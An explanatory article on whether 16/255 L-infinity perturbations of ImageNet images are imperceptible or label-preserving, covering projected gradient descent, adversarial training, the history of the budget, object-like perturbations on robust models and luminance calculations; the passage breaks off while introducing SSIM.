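# Are 16/255 perturbations of ImageNet images still imperceptible, and what should robustness mean for ImageNet?

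## What a perturbation budget is, and how 16/255 came to be used on ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "washer" or "digital clock", from a fixed list. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the classifier picks a wrong class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust if its answers stay correct under such alterations. To measure robustness, they must first decide how much the attacker may change the picture. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they have often let the attacker change every colour value by up to 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They write this limit as 16/255.

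Whether the limit makes sense depends on two easily confused questions: whether people can see a change of that size, and whether the change alters what the picture shows. If an attack adds something like a bird to a photograph of a dog, a classifier that labels the image "bird" is not clearly wrong.

### Measuring a change to a picture

In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means the part of the collection used for a yearly recognition contest from 2010 on. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a classification task with photographs from Flickr and other search engines, 1,000 classes, and one correct class per photograph. No class contains another, but many are closely related, and a good classifier has to separate some that look very much alike. Researchers usually crop the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel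 has a red, a green and a blue value, so a cropped photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers.

A perturbation is the difference, value by value, between the altered picture and the original. If a colour value was 120 and is now 126, the perturbation at that place is 6. To give the whole perturbation δ a single size, researchers use a norm. Two matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

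The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value in an image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, changing 100 of them by 0.1 each gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 1. Changing one value from 0 to 1 also gives an L2 norm of 1, but the L-infinity norm rises to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use both norms and warn that neither perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

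The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The ball is the set of all pictures within the budget of a given picture. Under the L-infinity norm, the ball is a box. At 16/255, each of the picture's 150,528 values can independently take any of 33 settings, from 16 below the original to 16 above. Values near black or white have fewer settings because they can't go below 0 or above 255. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of an early attack toolkit, notes that a larger ε fools the model more often but is easier for a person to notice.

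The original rationale for the L-infinity budget came from the precision of image files. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that an ordinary image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react if every value changes by less than that. The paper also explained why classifiers react anyway. If a linear model has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has a great many, even though no input changes by more than ε. The paper's ImageNet demonstration needed a budget of about 1/255. The file-precision argument is a good one for budgets of about that size, but it doesn't support 16/255.

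### One attack, step by step

Most of the ImageNet work discussed here uses an attack called projected gradient descent. The attacker has full access to the model (a "white-box" setting) and tries to increase a measure of how badly the model is doing. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90 per cent and 2.3 when it is 10 per cent.

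Follow one colour value that starts at 120, with a budget of 16. It may end anywhere from 104 to 136.

1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For every colour value, the gradient shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
2. The attacker moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss. With a step size of 1, the value goes to 121 or to 119. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
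3. The attacker clips the result back into the ball. A value that has reached 137 returns to 136.
4. The attacker starts again from the altered picture, because the gradient there is no longer the same.

In symbols, with *y* for the true class and α for the step size:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) described the procedure in this form. It used a step size of 1 and a rule of thumb that gives 20 steps at a budget of 16, enough to reach the edge of the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the attack stronger by starting from a random point inside the ball, and that version is now called "projected gradient descent".

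This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class in advance and takes steps that lower the loss for that class. The distinction matters more on ImageNet than on small datasets with ten clearly different classes, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues found such mistakes uninteresting and instead targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. But the untargeted attack is the harder test for a defender, since it can succeed with any of 999 wrong answers. Similar classes also make it harder to decide whether the original label still applies, because an attacker needs to change the image less before a fair judge might hesitate between them.

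Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A longer or better-designed attack may succeed where this one failed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

The best-established defence turns the attack into training material. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model's training pictures throughout training and teaches the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

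$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to make this worst loss small on average. A robust model is one trained this way or by a similar method, and any other model is an ordinary model.

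The formula uses the same label *y* for every δ in the ball, so it assumes that every image within the budget still belongs to the original class, and it penalises the model for any other answer. Mądry and colleagues said they wanted the allowed set to capture "perceptual similarity". They took the L-infinity ball as a natural first choice and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. The assumption is uncontroversial for a small ε, but as ε grows, someone has to check whether people still see the original class in the perturbed images.

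### Imperceptible and label-preserving

A perturbation is imperceptible if people cannot tell the altered picture from the original better than chance under stated viewing conditions. For example, Carlini and Wagner made a standard ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step on the 0 to 255 scale that nobody can see.

A perturbation is label-preserving if people still give the altered picture its original class, whether or not they notice the change. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the handwritten digits of MNIST with a budget of a quarter of the full brightness range, about 64 steps out of 255. The change is obvious, but people still read the digits easily because each pixel means little more than "ink" or "no ink". Photographs are not so simple, so the same budget cannot be assumed to preserve their labels.

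An imperceptible change preserves the label, since people who cannot tell two pictures apart have no basis for naming them differently. A visible change can also preserve the label, as the digits show. Other perturbations change the true class. If a model keeps its old answer on such a picture, it has made an invariance error, but a robustness test will score the answer as correct. Identifying these pictures requires an oracle, a source of the true label for any picture, which in practice means a group of human judges.

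### How 16 became the number

The first stated reason for using 16/255 dates from 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. Before printing any, they ran several attacks on an ordinary model, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets from 2 to 128. The simplest attack, which takes a single large step, made the images unrecognisable at the largest budgets. Attacks that take many small steps did much less visible damage. From then on they used only budgets of 16 or less. In their view, people would see changes of that size as slight noise or not notice them, and the attacks already caused plenty of errors within that range.

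That remark is the closest thing to a justification in the early history of the number, but it records only the researchers' own impression, which they did not test on observers, and it concerns attacks on an ordinary model. Earlier, the same paper defines an adversarial example as "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original. Noise that people perceive as small is still perceptible, so the remark does not justify 16 under that definition. It supports the weaker claim that this kind of noise leaves the object recognisable.

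Later the same year, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried adversarial training on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), again with a maximum budget of 16. They had noticed that a model trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget, so they drew a new value between 0 and 16 for each training image, with small values more likely than large ones. They tested at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

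A contest then spread the range to many more teams. Google Brain organised it for the 2017 edition of NIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the final round included 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. The organisers split 5,000 new ImageNet-like pictures into batches of 100 and drew a budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. They clipped every submitted picture so that no team could exceed the budget. If the draw was even, about a quarter of the pictures had a budget of 16/255. The organisers give no reason for choosing these four values. On visibility, they write only that in many cases a person does not notice the modification at all, and that perturbations from many attacks look like high-frequency noise.

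In 2018 the largest budget in the range became the standard setting. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were the first to apply the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to ImageNet. They added a term that pushes the model towards similar raw outputs ("logits") for an image and its attacked version. In evaluation, they varied the budget, the step size and the number of steps, and reported the worst result. The largest budget they tried was 16/255, and they did not explain why they stopped there. They used 76.5/255 on MNIST and 12/255 on a dataset of house numbers, so they were plainly not applying a single threshold of human vision to every dataset. They also called norm-bounded attacks a "simplified task" that they chose because it suits benchmarks, and they expected real attackers to do something else.

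Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, re-tested the publicly released models a few months later. They plotted results for every budget from 0 to 16/255, let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20, and found that the defence did not hold at 16/255. Their wording made 16/255, previously the maximum in a list of attack settings, the budget for judging the defence.

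A limit of 16 had become a convention by the end of 2018. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained and tested at 16, following the protocol of the logit-pairing paper, and described the setting as "a challenging case for defenders on ImageNet". They justified the limit by its difficulty and by comparison with earlier work, and assumed that the perturbations are either imperceptible to people or look like noise that does not hinder recognition. Like the 2016 remark, this assumption allows visible perturbations as long as people can still recognize what the image shows. Their method also won the defence track of a 2018 contest that set the limit at 32, twice the maximum of the year before.

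The amount of computation required probably helped keep 16/255 in use. Kannan and colleagues needed 53 machines for about six days to train a model, and Xie and colleagues needed 128 graphics processors for one and a half to two days. Few groups had the computing resources to repeat such runs at several budgets, and anyone who wanted to compare a new defence with the published ones had to use the same budget.

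### Two budgets since 2019

Defence research on ImageNet began to shift from 16/255 to 4/255 in 2019. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) reported their headline results at 4/255 in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, a paper mainly about making robust training need less computation. For comparison, they retrained two older defences at that budget, including feature denoising. They also reported results at 16/255, but suspected that this budget was too large because the attacked pictures seemed to contain parts of other objects. The logit-pairing and denoising papers had measured white-box robustness on ImageNet with targeted attacks, while Qin and colleagues used accuracy under untargeted attacks as their main measure. They raised their doubts about 16/255 directly after reporting that every defence did badly there. There were therefore two motives for a smaller budget,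 that the pictures had changed too much and that nobody could defend them, and the history alone does not show how much each mattered.

Smaller budgets have drawn objections too. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public benchmark that ranks defences under one standard set of attacks. Its most commonly reported ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, with a budget of 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls even this budget "unrealistically strong", because simple detection programs spot the attacked pictures almost every time, and detection seems to get easier as resolution rises. But a program can pick up statistical traces that no person would see, so this finding doesn't answer either of the questions about people.

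Research on transferred attacks continued to use the larger budgets. In these attacks, the attacker prepares an image using available models, then uses it against a model they cannot inspect. For example, *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides 216,000 attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, split equally among budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255. It describes such modifications in general as "often imperceptible" and as leaving image quality intact, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can see a change of 16 or 32 steps. Researchers probably use larger budgets because an attack is usually less effective on a model of a different design. The contests of 2017 and 2018, with their limits of 16 and 32, also required attacks on models the attackers could not inspect.

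For detectors of generated images, a perturbation of 16/255 does not change the correct label, which depends only on whether a generator made the picture. A visible perturbation can still be a problem for the attacker. For an ImageNet classifier, the correct label depends on what the picture shows, so a large enough perturbation can make the original label wrong.

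## What attacked images look like at 16/255

In 2019, Qin and colleagues looked at ImageNet pictures attacked at 16/255 and thought they saw "super-imposed object parts of other classes". They called for a debate on what "robustness for ImageNet" ought to mean. Their observation is easy to misread because it concerns attacks on a robust model, which look very different from attacks on ordinary models.

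### The bobsled picture

The published evidence is one photograph of a bobsled, the first image in the ImageNet validation set. Qin and colleagues attacked it three times at 16/255. They had trained the target model with the method their paper introduces, which keeps the loss nearly linear within the perturbation ball. The model classified the image as "washer" after one attack and "snowmobile" after another. For each attack, the figure shows the original image, the attacked image and the magnified perturbation.

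They point out that faint shapes have appeared on the white background and that the curb on the right, which a viewer might expect beside a bobsled, has disappeared. The attacks in their evaluations would tend to produce both changes, because they maximise the raw score of a wrong class minus the raw score of the true class. They can increase this difference by removing signs of a bobsled as well as by adding signs of a washer.

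Qin and colleagues hedge most of their conclusions. They "speculate" that the 16/255 budget is too large and, in an appendix, "hypothesize" that it lies beyond the range where a change leaves visual perception largely unaffected. But they state outright that the perturbations are no longer imperceptible, and this alone would rule out the budget for them, since they hold that adversarial perturbations should be imperceptible by definition. The object parts bear on whether the original label still applies, but the picture is weaker evidence on that question, because a bobsled without a curb is still a bobsled and they never say that a person would call the attacked picture a washer.

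A single photograph can't show how often such changes occur, but this one is the first validation picture, so it is less likely to have been chosen as a striking case. The paper reports no test with observers. It also shows no attack on an ordinary model at 16/255 and none on a robust ImageNet model at 4/255, so the figure doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the perturbation budget and how much from the model.

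For both the washer and the snowmobile attack, the figure gives the model's prediction as "tench", a freshwater fish, next to the true label "bobsled". If this is reported correctly, the model was wrong before the attack began, which is plausible because it misclassified about half of the unaltered test pictures. But tench is also class 0 in the usual ImageNet numbering, so the word may come from an unfilled value in the plotting script. If the model was already wrong, no attack was needed to produce an error on this picture. The faint shapes would still show what the model responds to, which is the more useful thing to learn from the figure.

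In another comparison in the same appendix, Qin and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255. They had trained both with only two attack steps per training picture. The perturbation for the model trained with standard adversarial training looked like random noise, and the strongest attack reduced that model's accuracy to zero. The perturbation for the model trained with their own method did not look like noise, and that model kept 44.5 per cent accuracy. They say a noise-like perturbation is often a sign of "gradient obfuscation", in which training has made the loss so jagged that the gradient misleads the attacker, although adversarial examples still exist. So they treat structure in the perturbation as a good sign about a defence but a bad sign about the budget. Both judgements make sense given why robust models produce structured perturbations.

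### Why attacks on robust models draw objects

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an explanation using a toy problem. A classifier must predict a label *y*, which is either +1 or −1. Its inputs are one strong feature, which equals *y* 95 per cent of the time, and *d* weak features, each a random number with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

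Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.04. Each feature's sign matches the label only about 52 per cent of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak features, because together they predict the label better than the strong one does.

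An attacker who can change every value by up to 2η, here 0.08, can shift each weak feature towards the wrong label. Each weak feature's mean becomes −η*y*, and their average is now wrong more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.08 can't change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training at this budget makes a linear classifier give the weak features no weight, so it is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack. They found something similar when they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The robust classifier gave no weight to any pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the training budget.

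In a photograph, the weak features would be faint regularities spread over many thousands of colour values, which people ignore. To fool an ordinary model, an attacker changes all of these features slightly, and the result looks like noise. A robust model has learned not to use them. It relies on features that take a larger change to create or remove, such as edges, shapes and strong textures, most of which people also see. An attacker has to alter those features to change the model's answer.

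Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The gradient had no coherent pattern for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed the edges and other visible features of the object, even though they had only scaled and clipped the values for display. When they ran attacks with a large budget, the resulting images looked like noisy versions of the original for ordinary networks and often looked like members of another class for adversarially trained ones.

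The attacks that produced these pictures had budgets larger than 16/255. On a version of ImageNet with many of its classes merged into broad groups such as dog, bird and insect, the L-infinity budget was 0.25, or about 64/255, and the L2 budget was 40. Tsipras and colleagues chose such values to make the changes visible, and they note that perturbations of this size could "truly change the class of the image". They also blended original and attacked pictures in different proportions and got smooth transitions between classes. If the full perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 64/255, a blend with a quarter of it has a norm of 16/255. An attack at 16/255 should therefore produce at least a faint version of the same features, which is roughly what Qin and colleagues describe.

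This can happen even when the model was trained at a small budget. The robust models of Tsipras and colleagues had an L-infinity training budget of only 0.005, a little over 1/255. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports the same kind of gradients in models trained at small budgets, even though these models have little robustness and are about as accurate as ordinary ones. The test budget therefore limits how much an attack can change an image, while even a small training budget can be enough to make the changes resemble an object.

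*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) uses this effect to make pictures. Targeted attacks on robust models turned blurry random starting points into images of a chosen class, hand-drawn sketches into animals, and horses into zebras. The paper's ImageNet model classified only 45 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but attacks on it could still produce recognisable features of the 1,000 classes. The budgets were again large, with an L2 norm of 40 for generating images, 60 for turning horses into zebras, and 300 for the introductory figure. Turning a cropped ImageNet picture from entirely black to entirely white is a change of 388. A budget of 300 therefore lets the attacker replace most of the picture, so the introductory figure shows the direction in which the gradient moves an image, but not how far an attack can move it at 16/255.

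They also trained a model to tell horses from zebras and to resist L-infinity attacks, then tried and failed to turn images of zebras into horses, apparently because the model had come to associate "horse" with blue sky. An attack changes whatever the model relies on, which may be the background. The missing curb in the bobsled picture looks like another example.

Later papers on other models report similar results. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) gives examples of large-budget targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 images, which add features of the target class when the model is robust but not when it is ordinary. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes an attack on a model that processes each image at several resolutions. The attack adds shading to a blurry sting ray so that it looks rounder and more like a mouse, and the model's prediction changes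 from "ray" with 90 per cent confidence to "shrew" with 30 per cent. These descriptions are the researchers' own impressions, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested human observers in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They found that perturbations from robust models change what people report, while perturbations of the same L2 size from an ordinary model hardly do.

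### Why the gradients of robust models match human perception

Researchers call gradients that highlight features people recognise "perceptually aligned". The toy problem explains why a robust model drops faint features, but not why the remaining directions should lead to plausible pictures. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that treats natural pictures as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. Some small changes to a photograph lead along the surface to another natural-looking picture, but most, such as random speckle, lead off it.

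Let *f* be the model's output for one class, *u* a small random change to the picture *x*, and *u*<sub>off</sub> the part of that change that leads off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, as the changes become very small,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\|\nabla f-\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

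where ∇<sup>on</sup>*f* is the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. The left side compares the model's reaction to off-surface changes with its reaction to changes of every kind. The right side is the share of the gradient that points off the surface. If a model barely reacts to speckle, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the surface, and an attacker who follows it will move towards other natural-looking pictures.

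Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, both along the surface and off it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that models still lose their off-surface sensitivity first, because the training pictures all lie on the surface. A model needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, but it can lose the rest without becoming less accurate on those pictures.

Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks to different degrees of robustness and compared each network's gradients with those of an image generator, which estimates how to change a picture to make it more probable. The resemblance grew with robustness up to a point, then fell. Beyond that point, the models had also begun to lose sensitivity to changes along the surface, and their accuracy dropped steeply. They found the same rise and fall on a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet.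 For full-size ImageNet, they used existing robust models and found only the rise.

Srinivas and colleagues call the last stage "excessive robustness" and suggest that no model should be more robust than the best possible classifier for the task. Unlike the objection Qin and colleagues raised to large budgets, this one concerns what a model loses when training penalizes it for responding to real differences between images, whether or not anyone can see the perturbation. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way, and that the image generator is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier.

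Alignment and robustness also seem to go together when researchers constrain a model's gradients directly. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports nearly the best robustness then known on ImageNet from a method that never attacks the training pictures and only penalises large gradients on them. Encouraging the gradients to concentrate on the edges in a picture also made models considerably more robust, without any other penalty. If the two properties are this closely linked, attacks on a robust model should produce visible features whichever known method was used to build it.

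In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, altered it until the network was at least 90 per cent confident of the class, repeated this many times, and estimated in how many independent directions the results varied. For a standard ImageNet network, they varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. When the region for every class extends in nearly every independent direction, some part of the region for "washer" lies very close to any photograph of a bobsled, and images in that part need not look like a washer to anyone.

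Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found smaller regions in the more robust ones, as this account predicts. But even the most robust networks had regions vastly larger than those of natural pictures, and only the few classes with the smallest regions showed signs of matching human perception. This limits what we can infer from the bobsled. A robust model still makes some mistakes that make no sense to people, so a successful attack on it at 16/255 does not prove that the picture's meaning has changed.

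### A visible pattern on an ordinary model

An attack on an ordinary model can also produce something people recognise, if the attacker doesn't follow the gradient. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) used patterns from computer graphics, including Perlin noise, a standard way to make natural-looking textures for films. They turned the Perlin noise into distinct bands, limited it to 16 steps out of 255, and added it to photographs without any knowledge of the model. For comparison, they used noise that moved every colour value by 16 steps, randomly up or down.

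Random noise and Perlin noise with the same L-infinity norm had very different effects on Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet model. The model misclassified 22.3 per cent of 5,000 unaltered pictures. When Co and colleagues added one random-noise pattern to all the pictures, the error rate rose to about 27 per cent, almost no matter which of 10,000 such patterns they used. The median Perlin pattern raised it to 57.7 per cent and the strongest to 73.2 per cent.

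The first example in Co and colleagues' paper is a photograph of a tabby cat. The classifier gave "tabby" a probability of 71 per cent before the attack, but with the pattern added, its first choice was "shower curtain", at 24 per cent. Co and colleagues treat this as an error and use the norm limit in place of a requirement that the true label stay the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) instead see the pattern as making the cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is a valid ImageNet class. They consider random noise of the same size meaningless.

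Neither paper reports asking people what they see in this picture, and the classifier's probabilities don't strongly favour the second reading. After the attack, "tabby", "tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat" still had a combined 35 per cent, more than "shower curtain", which came first partly because ImageNet divides cats into several classes.

A resemblance of this kind doesn't explain most of the errors that Co and colleagues found either. They looked for patterns that pushed pictures towards a class with a similar texture, and "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain" did come up often with Perlin noise. With one pattern of another type, Gabor noise, 38 per cent of the misclassified pictures were labelled "window screen". But for about 80 per cent of the Perlin patterns, even the most common wrong class accounted for no more than a tenth of the pictures. Co and colleagues think that the patterns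 mainly disturb simple features that the networks use for every class. In most of these pictures, a person would probably see a familiar object behind a banded texture, so the change is visible but presumably leaves the correct label the same.

They also caution that, at equal size, coarse patterns seem easier to see than fine ones. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate a similar point with the L2 norm. In one ImageNet picture, a change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is, by their account, imperceptible. The example shows that perturbations of the same size can have very different content, but it is weak evidence about 16/255 because an L2 budget allows large changes to a few colour values.

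How a 16/255 perturbation looks depends on the model under attack and the method of attack. Kurakin and colleagues looked at attacks on an ordinary model in 2016 and saw small noise, while Qin and colleagues looked at attacks on a robust model three years later and saw parts of objects. Both descriptions can be accurate. Researchers who accepted 16/255 because of the earlier pictures used that budget mainly to test defences. Those pictures came from the wrong kind of model for that purpose, because attacks on a successful defence are the most likely to add features of another class.

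## How large a 16/255 change is: calculations and image-distance scores

The faint shapes that Qin and colleagues noticed were on the white background of the bobsled photograph. A change of 16 steps is easiest to see on a plain background like this one.

### How much the light changes

Colour values are not proportional to light. Most image files and screens follow a standard called sRGB, which spends more of its 256 values on dark tones than on bright ones. If the red, green and blue values of a pixel are equal, and *c* is that value divided by 255, the pixel's luminance (the light it gives off, as a fraction of white) is

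$$Y = \left(\frac{c + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

for all but the darkest greys. Mid-grey, at 128, has a luminance of 0.216. Raising it by 16 steps to 144 gives 0.279, an increase of 29 per cent.

| Starting grey | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grey (32), raised | 22% | 47% | 105% |
| Mid-grey (128), raised | 7% | 14% | 29% |
| White (255), lowered | 3.5% | 7% | 14% |

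Percentages are a sensible unit here because, in bright light, the smallest change people can see is a roughly constant fraction of the background (Weber's law). In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) combined measurements from 18 studies into one model of human contrast sensitivity. They note that the law fails in dim light, where people need a larger percentage change to notice a difference. The first row of the table therefore overstates how visible a change to a dark area would be.

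The table also covers only equal changes to all three channels, but an attack sets each channel separately. Green supplies about 72 per cent of the luminance of a grey pixel, red 21 per cent and blue 7 per cent. Raising only the blue value of a mid-grey pixel by 16 steps increases its luminance by just 2 per cent. Raising red and blue by 16 steps and lowering green by 16 makes the pixel about 10 per cent darker and slightly purple. People see coarse patches of colour much better than fine ones, so colour speckle that varies from pixel to pixel is hard to notice.

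Vision scientists compare such numbers with a contrast threshold, the smallest contrast at which people can detect a simple pattern on a uniform background. The threshold varies from person to person and depends on how fine the pattern is, how large it is, and how far it is from where the person is looking. Even the model of Ashraf and colleagues, which accounts for all these properties of the pattern, typically differs from the measured sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5.

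Eye charts give a rough idea of how visible a 16/255 change is. According to *Validation of Computer-Adaptive Contrast Sensitivity as a Tool to Assess Visual Impairment*, low-contrast letter charts typically use a contrast of 1.25 or 2.5 per cent, and people with good sight can read the larger letters on them. A letter-sized patch of white darkened by 16 steps would have five to eleven times that contrast, so anyone who can read such a chart should see it easily. A patch darkened by only 4 steps would have a contrast of 3.5 per cent, which is also above both figures, so even the smaller budget doesn't guarantee an invisible change on a plain background. Most perturbations are harder to see than these patches because they are finer than letters and lie on photographs, which are rarely plain.

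### Texture, viewing distance and resolution

A pattern is harder to detect on top of other patterns of similar size, an effect called masking. Suppose the values in a patch of grass vary with a standard deviation of 40 steps. A perturbation that moves every value up or down by 16 steps, unrelated to the grass pattern, raises the standard deviation to about 43. In a clear sky, the same perturbation raises it from almost nothing to 16.

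Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, saw that the perturbation in their attacked ImageNet pictures tended to show in flat regions and disappear into heavily textured ones. Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, object to a single limit for the whole picture because it would have to be very small to keep changes invisible in flat areas such as the sky. They instead scale the limit to the variation among neighbouring pixels.

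Viewing distance and display size affect whether people notice a perturbation, because the eye responds to the angle that a pattern covers. On a common desktop screen with 38 pixels per centimetre, seen from 60 centimetres, one degree of the visual field covers about 40 pixels, and a picture 224 pixels wide covers less than six degrees. The finest possible pattern, with alternating lighter and darker pixels, repeats every two pixels, or 20 times per degree. People are much less sensitive to such fine patterns than to ones that repeat a few times per degree. If the viewer moves back to 120 centimetres, the pattern repeats 40 times per degree, and few people could see it at this contrast. If someone instead enlarges the picture to four times its width, the pattern repeats only five times per degree, close to where sensitivity is best, and a picture that passed as unaltered in a small window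 can look plainly speckled.

Stepping back hides a coarse shape less than it hides pixel noise. The eye is also more sensitive to larger patterns, up to a limit, because it combines information over an area. A faint object part about 50 pixels across should therefore be easier to see than pixel noise of the same L-infinity norm. Attacks on robust models tend to produce such shapes, so their 16/255 perturbations are harder to call imperceptible.

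### The same budget in the L2 norm

The L2 norm gives another view of the budget. If a perturbation changes each of *n* values by exactly ε, its L2 norm is ε√*n*, and no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget has a larger one. In general,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A cropped ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so √*n* is about 388 and a budget of 16/255 allows an L2 norm of up to about 24.3. The limit is about 12.2 at 8/255 and 6.1 at 4/255. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, so the usual budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to about 1.7.

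The largest L2 norm at 16/255 on ImageNet is thus 14 times the largest at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, although each value may move only twice as far. Most of that gap exists because ImageNet images have more values, so it is weak evidence about visibility, though the extra values do give an attacker more to change.

Turning a square of 14 by 14 pixels from white to black also has an L2 norm of almost exactly 24.3, and such a square could cover a bird's head. This change lies far outside the L-infinity ball at 16/255, because it changes each value in the square by 255 steps. A change of norm 24.3 fits in the ball only if it is spread evenly over the whole picture. Similarly, the pineapple of Tramèr and colleagues has an L2 norm of 19, which is below 24.3, but an attacker couldn't necessarily draw it by changing each value by at most 16 steps.

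Real attacks often change pixel values by less than the limit allows. *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on ordinary ImageNet models with a limit of 16/255. It measures the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. Projected gradient descent produced a change of about 7/255. Variants with momentum, which carry over part of the previous iteration's direction, reached about 12/255, and attacks that push every value to the limit reached 16/255. For a 224 by 224 picture, these correspond to L2 norms of about 10.7, 18.3 and 24.3.

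The attacks that used more of the allowed change also fooled more models that the attacker had not seen. When Chen and colleagues stopped every attack at a root-mean-square change of 15, the success rates became nearly equal. Much of the apparent advantage of some methods had therefore come from larger perturbations under the same nominal budget. Two papers that both report "16/255" may have tested perturbations whose L2 norms differ by a factor of two.

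### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

Norms don't depend on where in the picture a change falls, so researchers also use scores meant to match how different the altered picture and the original look to people.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares luminance, contrast and structure, as an overview by appliedAI, a German AI institute, explains. For two corresponding patches *x* and *y*, the usual formula is

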